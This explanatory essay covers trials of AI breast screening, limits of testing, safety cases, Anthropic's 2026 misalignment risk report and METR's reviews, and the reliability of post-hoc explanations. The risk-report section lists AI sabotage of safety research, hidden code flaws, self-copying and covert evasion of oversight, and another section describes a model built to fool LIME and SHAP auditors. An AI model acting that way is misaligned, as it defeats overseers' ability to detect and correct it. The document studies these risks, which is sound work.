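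The best evidence for London's approach comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

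Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports a 29% increase in detection (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

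Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some tumours would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* presents it as somewhat reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Another test is to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. If the 6.4 cancers that screening found per 1,000 women in the AI group were 80.5% of the total, the total was about 7.95, which leaves about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. The same calculation gives about 1.78 for the other group. The interval cancer rate was therefore about 12% lower with AI, but with some 53,000 women in each group, that is a difference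 of only about a dozen cancers, which could easily be chance.

So a hospital can learn that this way of using AI is at least as good as the old one without learning how the network scores a scan. It can't conclude that radiologists are unnecessary, since a radiologist still read every scan. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The case against autonomous black boxes may weaken as evidence accumulates. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI and radiologists read the same scans, AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the study's standard for being no worse.

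A trial also covers only the software version it tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. In the later comparison of versions, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but MASAI did not test it. Aspirin stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their software, and a full trial of each version could take longer than the version stays in use.

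### How many tests would be enough

Screening finds several cancers in every thousand women, so a trial of 106,000 can measure the detection rate quite well. Rare disasters are much harder to measure. A system that has passed *n* tests in a row may still have a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect record, set

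(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A bound of one in 100 million therefore needs about 300 million trials without a failure. At one trial a second, that would take nine and a half years. If the system fails once along the way, the required number of trials rises to about 474 million. Even a failure rate of one in 100 million would mean about one failure a day for a service that handles 100 million requests daily.

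A developer with enough computers could run 300 million trials quickly, but it is harder to make the trials independent and draw them from the conditions in which people will use the system. If testers produce 300 million prompts by rewording the same thousand, they may learn little more than they would from the original thousand. The women in the MASAI trial came from the population the software was meant to serve, but nobody can sample next year's users in the same way. Developers also cannot measure the rate of catastrophes by letting them happen, so testers have to look for warning signs.

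The same arithmetic applies to proofs, because people have to test the assumptions behind them. The power-grid plan was safe only if demand and wind had at most a one-in-a-million chance per hour of leaving their predicted ranges. To support that figure by counting hours alone, the grid operator would need three million hours of records, which is more than 340 years, and the future climate would have to resemble the past climate.

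Sometimes an assumption is wrong in a way nobody thought to test. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of using a computer's circuit diagram to prove that a program can't change a particular memory cell. In the "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the one in the middle.

Even so, a proof can make testing more manageable. Instead of testing the AI system's plans, the grid operator has to test the assumptions about wind, demand and equipment, which engineers already know a good deal about.

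### Threat models and safety cases

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that roughly a million developers use to test software. A developer writes down a property that should always hold, and the tool searches for an input that breaks it. For the bank's scoring software, the property could be that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Hypothesis would generate many pairs of applicants who differ only in income and report any pair that broke the property. It might miss a rare exception, but the bank wouldn't need a full specification or a proof.

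In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the safety methods in use, but thinks some papers badly oversell it. He considers model weights far too large to verify, and thinks a world model mostly moves the problem elsewhere. He would rather people spent their time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

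Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that Tegmark's proposal to use AI to write verified software would let people avoid the risks of general AI. He broadly favours such software, but he expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people will still have to deal with its risks there. He does not expect AI to remain a tool that only answers questions, because a user can ask it for the best next action, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat the process in a loop.

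A threat model lists dangers. A *safety case* uses that list to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For an AI model, a developer could build one like this:

1. State the claim, including which model it covers, who will use it and for how long.
2. List the ways the model could cause the harm in question.
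3. For each one, argue that the model isn't capable of it, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try.
4. Support each argument with evidence, such as test results or records from monitoring.
5. State the assumptions and what would show them to be wrong, then let outsiders attack the case.

The developer has to repeat this whenever the model or its use changes enough to undermine the argument.

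Anthropic's August 2026 risk report follows much the same pattern. For misalignment, it covers the company's Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called "Model 2". It lists eight routes to catastrophe, including a model that deliberately does poor safety research, hides flaws in code that could help later models, or copies itself to computers outside the company. It then makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because the fact that Anthropic has seen little misbehaviour is much less reassuring if the models could hide it.

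Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had previously rated it "very low" and raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Some invented numbers show how such an argument can fail. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, a 1 in 50 chance that it is capable enough to act on it, and a 1 in 10 chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the next model has a 1 in 2 chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1 in 400. But a more capable model may also be better at avoiding monitoring. If monitoring would miss half of its attempts, the risk is 1 in 80.

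### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's case

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examines the August report's case on misalignment. The reviewers read the internal version of the report but had no other special access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

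Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

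This is a serious criticism even though the reviewers agreed with the conclusion. An argument based on the models' limited capabilities stops holding when they improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve them. The case would then have to rely on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) assessed the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed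 on the report's evidence alone.

For the August report, METR had much more access to Anthropic's data on this question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A safety case should be able to persuade someone who doesn't already accept its conclusion, and the February and August cases did not meet that standard. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the whole field is moving too fast towards formal cases and audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training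 taught the model to do well on such tests. Companies' claims are also too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

A requirement also needs consequences for failing it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a dispute over the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy. Nathan Calvin complained that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But if a developer can go ahead with an inadequate safety case, the requirement only obliges it to report on safety.

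For more ordinary uses of AI, Newman wants independent audits and updated liability rules to impose the consequences. Her Brookings essay describes how students in England protested when they learned that a simple algorithm had based their exam results partly on their schools' past performance, which favoured rich schools. Understanding the algorithm made them trust it less. Newman is right that an explanation didn't make the results fair, but it helped the students see what was wrong with them. That is a good reason to keep explanations even if they aren't the main requirement.

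### Stopping instead of proving

On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, though people sometimes object that they are asking for the impossible. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Even if such a proof were possible, they doubt that requiring it would be worthwhile, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

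Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping because they think this risk is not justified. In their view, developers would be growing a superintelligence with drives only loosely related to what its operators intended, which they expect to go wrong by default. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where the driver should stop because of the cliff, whether or not anyone has proved that the seatbelts work.

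Yudkowsky, Soares, Tegmark and Omohundro would all keep today's developers from releasing a superintelligence, but they disagree about why. For Tegmark and Omohundro, the lack of a proof is reason enough to refuse, and a valid proof would remove the objection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that superintelligence is dangerous, so they have to show that disaster is likely, but they don't have to defend a standard that almost no technology meets.

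The argument's weak point is its estimate of how likely disaster is. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no failure rate to measure, and the estimate depends on reasoning from how developers train AI and how little they understand the result. Someone can accept that training gives developers poor control over a model's goals and still expect developers to find the worst problems in time.

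Soares has also argued that AI companies' leaders concede much of his case. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he points out that they regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, then justify building it by saying they can do so more safely than their competitors. Soares is not sure whether that is moral, but he thinks anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

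According to Soares, an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, and the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. Tests of current models won't settle whether Soares or Amodei is right. If those models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, as METR's reviewers believe, good results are weak evidence of how safe a superintelligence would be.

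## Whether explanations are accurate, and the case for models people can read

London would rather rely on trials than on explanations, partly because plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Researchers can test whether explanations of AI systems are any better. They can change a model and see whether its explanation changes, or build a model whose workings they know and see whether a post-hoc method describes it correctly. They can also measure whether people who receive explanations make better decisions.

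### Explanations that ignore the model

A *saliency map* is a post-hoc explanation for an image model that highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the output most. If a network identifies a bird in a photograph, the map might highlight the head and wings. People tend to judge these maps by whether they look right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is a poor test.

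"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two better tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the network should change. The second shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trains a new network to memorise the wrong labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

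Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. The bird still stood out clearly even when the network could no longer recognise birds. Simple gradient maps, which show how much the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, passed both tests. After randomisation, maps from integrated gradients, a popular method, still looked like the bird but no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the answer and which against. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps.

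*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation's maps for a trained network highlighted the correct object and looked clearly different from its maps for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on other tasks. But if a picture contains only one object, an outline of that object will look like a good explanation of almost any model.

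Randomisation is also a useful check on newer tools. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse dictionaries often got similar scores on trained language models and on models with random weights.

### Hiding race from an auditor

LIME and SHAP alter a person's data and record how the model's output changes, but the altered copies often don't resemble any real person's data. If a bank records employment in whole years, for example, an applicant with 1.4 years must be artificial. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to build models that discriminate against real people but not on the altered copies, so the explanations hide the discrimination.

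Each model had three parts: a biased model *f*, a harmless model ψ, and a detector trained to tell real records from altered copies. The combined model *e* worked as follows:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if the detector classes *x* as real, and ψ(*x*) if it doesn't

One experiment used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The biased model rated defendants as high-risk if they were African American and as low-risk otherwise. The harmless model used one made-up factor unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up factor first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, but the attack still removed race from first place for 84% of defendants. The combined model built to fool SHAP also agreed with the biased model less often, on 91% of real defendants, compared with 100% for the version built to fool LIME.

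An auditor could have detected this model's bias without using explanations, by comparing its results for real defendants of different races. A subtler bias would be harder to find, but the experiment is a good reason to check a model's decisions as well as its explanations.

### When explanations disagree

Honest users also have trouble when explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post-hoc methods, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method,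 or did not know how to choose.

Some disagreements are harmless because each method correctly answers a different question. For the applicant who scored 7, SHAP gives her year in the job a contribution of 0 because the average applicant also has one year. LIME gives years employed a weight of 1 because another year would add a point. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such differences to how a method fills in missing factors and how it treats interactions between factors. It also looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

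More worrying, a correctly calculated SHAP value can lead someone to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone, using different formulas. Both give a score of 7 to an income of 6, and both give other applicants an average score of 9. The SHAP value for income is therefore 7 − 9 = −2 at both banks. But raising income from 6 to 7 would raise the score to 8 at the first bank and lower it to 6 at the second. The applicant can't tell from the −2 whether earning a little more would raise or lower their score.

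Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.
- The method is *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds separate effects, each factor's contribution is the same as if the method explained that effect alone.
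- The factor can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison data lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that can bend freely outside that range, as ordinary neural networks can.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Now suppose someone uses a factor's contribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it". The *sensitivity* of her rule is its lowest chance of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it. The *specificity* is its lowest chance of correctly ruling it out in any model that has the first. The theorem states that

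specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule always has at least a 90% chance of detecting a falling score, there is some model with a rising score that the rule gets wrong at least 90% of the time. Someone using the rule could do as well by ignoring the model and guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to the bank's original formula, which is linear. Real networks might also avoid the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising or lowering a factor would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

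They propose testing the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off debt would help, the bank should rerun the model with a lower debt figure instead of inferring the answer from a SHAP value. This works for any model, provided someone has already decided what to test.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made it harder to call an explanation "faithful" without saying how faithfulness was measured. A common test removes the factors that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. But removed pixels must be replaced with something, such as black or random noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice affects which explanation methods come out best. Another measure checks whether the contributions add up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that "complete" methods pass trivially,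 because their contributions add up by design. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Results on particular tasks are mixed. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested explanations on 30 randomly chosen sales records. Hiding the data that the explanations ranked highest degraded the forecasts much faster than hiding data in random order. This is encouraging, but random order is a weak baseline that all but very poor explanations would beat.

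*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects. SHAP did no better than chance at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Bilodeau and colleagues' work would lead one to expect this kind of failure.

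Even a faithful explanation can depend on an arbitrary choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined cases from 20 datasets in which two models made the same prediction about the same person. In 76.8% of these cases, the models differed on at least one of the three most important factors, and in 8% they shared none of them. Two banks could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and both explanations could be accurate. A bank could also choose, from several equally accurate models, the one whose reasons would look best to a regulator.

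### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Even accurate explanations are of little use if people can't do anything with them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran a programme on this problem from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping them accurate, and to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who need to know why a system has flagged an event, and people in charge of autonomous vehicles.

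Eleven teams worked on explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, a manager of the programme, includes a chart with accurate but obscure deep learning at one end and less accurate but more explainable decision trees at the other. The slide labels the chart "notional", so it illustrates the assumption but is not evidence for it.

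About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision. Turek reports that participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. Interpreting them could take so much effort that people did worse. Letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

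The programme also found evidence against its starting assumption. One team used a technique developed for explanations to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, which raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. But the programme found no universal method of explanation, because different users need different explanations. The psychology team summarised theories of how people understand explanations but didn't manage to turn them into a computational model.

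*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, reports similar difficulties at Oregon State University. The researchers asked 124 people to predict an AI's moves in a simple strategy game and then describe how it made decisions. Participants saw saliency maps, charts of the rewards the AI expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both described the AI significantly better than those who saw neither, and predictions were inconsistent in every group. The researchers later gave people a step-by-step review procedure based on one the US Army uses. Those people found flaws in the AI's reasoning more reliably than others who had the same explanations without the procedure.

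MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, included tests of their methods on people.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many studies that seem to favour explanations used an AI that was much better at the task than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0%. Together they were right 74.6% of the time, so using the AI alone would have been more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a fairer test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with 1,626 participants and tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

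One task was to judge whether beer reviews were positive. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%, which was not significantly different. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

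More faithful explanations might not solve this. In a pilot study with 50 people in each group, the highlights came directly from the weights of a simple model, so they involved no approximation. People still relied more on the AI when it was mistaken.

This seems to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, but the effect may depend on how easily people can see the mistake. In another of Bansal's tasks, on book reviews, most people could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and explanations improved accuracy on those reviews.

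Studies of doctors have also given mixed results:

| Participants | Accuracy with AI alone | Accuracy with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians diagnosing melanoma | 72.3% (among 109 of them) | No significant change |
| 76 dermatologists diagnosing melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% (not significant) |

The first melanoma result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and the second from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. In the second study, 34 dermatologists improved with explanations, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports the neurosurgeons' results.

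*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit, from a trial in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But asking for reasoning also changed GPT-4's diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, because it left out the cases in which the format affected GPT-4's accuracy. The trial supports using the step-by-step format, but it doesn't show that reading the reasoning made the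 radiologists more accurate.

Feedback may matter more than the explanation itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same research and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants learned whether their answers had been correct, and with worse performance when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback was the cause, but people plausibly need to see an AI fail before they can learn which of its explanations to distrust.

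### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of black boxes that are explained afterwards. She argues that such an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful one would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%.

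Rudin and her colleagues also showed how to find good ones. A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the outcome. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list with the lowest value of

(mistakes ÷ people) + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that keeps the list short. Checking every list would take far too long, so the program eliminates large groups of them at once.

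Suppose there are 1,000 people in the data and λ is 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and makes 330 mistakes, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. The program now considers lists that begin with "if the person is male, predict arrest". This rule makes 360 mistakes, which later rules can't correct because the first rule already covers those cases. Every list that begins this way must therefore total at least 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37, so the program can discard them all. With 30 possible conditions, that eliminates 29 × 28 × 27 = 21,924 four-rule lists in one step. When no possible beginning could lead to a better list, the program has proved that its best list is optimal for those data and conditions, but not that the list will predict well for new people.

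Using the Broward County data, CORELS produced this list for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

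Rudin reports that this rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, and makes each kind of error about as often. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and a typing error in one of them is easy to miss. Anyone can check the three facts in the rule list, see that it treats young men more harshly, and argue about whether it should.

COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time, which makes the comparison less impressive. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using just age and prior convictions was as accurate. This is good evidence that courts gain nothing from COMPAS's complexity, but weaker evidence about the value of complexity where outcomes are easier to predict.

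Rudin argues that when data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. The 2026 finding that models often reach the same prediction for different reasons is consistent with this argument. When FICO and several universities held a contest in 2018 to explain a black-box credit model, Rudin's team submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

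Readable models are not always as accurate as black boxes. Caruana's pneumonia network was more accurate than the readable model his team preferred. Rudin sensibly proposes that an organisation that wants to use a black box should first report how accurate a readable model would be. If the readable model is as accurate, there is little excuse for the black box. If it is less accurate, people can see how much accuracy they would lose by insisting on it.

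Readable models don't automatically lead to better decisions either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people were shown the same model either as a black box or with its workings visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few factors were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following it when that would have helped, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A readable model is probably more useful to an auditor with a week to study it than to an official with two minutes per case.

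### Images and language

The main objection to Rudin's position is that it works for tables of data but not for images or language. Age and prior offences mean something on their own, so a person can judge a rule that uses them. A 224-by-224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and no single pixel indicates a tumour. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on the foundations of explainability, favours readable models where they are feasible but notes that nobody knows how to build a readable large language model.

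Rudin's group has tried to extend the idea to images with prototype networks, which identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a similar wing or beak. This is easier to follow than a saliency map, but the models are only partly readable because another neural network calculates the similarity, and no person can step through that calculation.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead trains a language model so that explanations of it will be accurate. An explanation must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes the input or the model. If testing this involves hiding words, the model must have been trained on text with hidden words, so that the test input isn't of an unfamiliar kind. This addresses the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, but it doesn't make the model small enough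 for anyone to read.

Rudin's rule is therefore a good default for credit and parole decisions. But applying it to breast screening would mean giving up software like that tested in the MASAI trial, and the trial is a better reason to trust that software than any saliency map.

### Explanations that carry proofs

One kind of explanation is always faithful to the model. In 2019 Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva described a method for finding a set of facts about a person that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the other facts are. The set must also be minimal, so that leaving out any one fact would break the guarantee.

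The refused applicant has an income of 6, a debt of 2 and one year in her job. To explain the refusal, start with all three facts and try removing each in turn:

1. **Remove years employed.** With income and debt fixed, the highest possible score is 12 − 6 + 3 = 9. The bank still has to refuse her, so this fact isn't needed.
2. **Remove income.** With only her debt fixed, an applicant with an income of 10 scores at least 20 − 6 + 0 = 14 and gets the loan. Income has to stay.
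3. **Remove debt.** With only her income fixed, an applicant with no debt scores at least 12 − 0 + 0 = 12 and gets the loan. Debt has to stay.

The explanation is "income of 6 and debt of 2", because the two together force a refusal and neither does so alone. Unlike the weights in LIME, this explanation is proved to hold for every applicant with that income and debt. A dishonest bank couldn't defeat it by detecting altered copies, because the proof covers the whole model, including any detector.

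The same calculations show her which facts are worth changing, but to find out how *much* to change them, she still needs a counterfactual.

Like any proof, the explanation depends on its assumptions, such as the three-year limit on years employed. The proof also has to cover combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the job. Ruling them out can make the explanation shorter, but someone has to specify those restrictions correctly. Proving that sex or age forced a decision also doesn't show that the model should work that way.

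The procedure needs only one check per factor, but how long each check takes depends on the model. For the bank's formula, each check is a line of arithmetic. Decision trees are also quick to check, because a program can follow every branch that remains open. For a neural network, each check means proving that no possible change to the remaining inputs alters the decision, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the *shortest* explanation is harder still, and Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that it is computationally hard even for decision trees. With images, even a minimal explanation may contain thousands of pixels, too many for anyone to use as an explanation even though the proof is correct.

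## Whether a proof about a model of the world protects the real world

A proof that an AI system will do no harm has to cover both the system and whatever it acts on, such as a power line, a warehouse or a human body, and nobody can describe those things completely. A bank proving facts about its scoring formula doesn't have this problem, because it can write out the whole formula. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the lack of a complete description rules out strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats, at least in the near term. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson and other critics.

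Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee would cover only a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Dickson adds that nobody can measure the world's starting conditions in enough detail, and that the gravest threats involve human bodies and minds, which are far too complicated to model. Another objection is that no drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money, which suggests that these proofs aren't practical.

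### What engineers proved about a Mars landing

Dickson's main example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021. During the descent, a navigation system compared pictures from the lander's camera with stored images of the ground so that the lander could correct its course. Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) verified the design of a chip in this system. Parts of the chip ran on separate clocks, and a signal that crossed between them at the wrong moment could have made the chip hang. The engineers used automated tools to find and prevent such faults. They also used a property checker, which explores every state a design can reach from any permitted input, whereas a simulation only samples those states.

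The proof was narrower than the guarantee about the lander's software that Dickson describes. The tools checked the chip's circuits, but a separate processor rejected false landmark matches and estimated the lander's position. The proof also didn't cover the Martian atmosphere, the accuracy of the stored images or a transistor that might fail on the journey. JPL relied on rigorous testing on Earth for the vision system as a whole, according to NASA JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021). The title of Hupcey and Campbell's article therefore greatly overstates what was proved.

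By Dickson's rough figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. That would be a valuable improvement, but it would not prove that a given mission will land successfully.

Aviation offers a better precedent for Ammann's side. In 2015 researchers published proofs about ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The proofs covered how the aircraft move as well as what the computer does, but they dealt with only part of the problem and assumed that each aircraft responds correctly to the system's advice and has no mechanical fault. People can prove things about models of physical systems, so the dispute is over how far to trust the models.

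### A memory cell that nobody wrote to

The rowhammer attack, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, is a good example of a model that deserved less trust than it got. Someone who wants to prove that a program can't alter a protected memory cell might argue as follows:

1. The program never writes to the protected cell.
2. A cell changes only when a program writes to it.
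3. Therefore the program can't change the protected cell.

A proof checker would accept this proof, but its second line is true only of the circuit diagram. In a real chip, activity in neighbouring cells can disturb the protected one. The researchers who first described this fault, in 2014, found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

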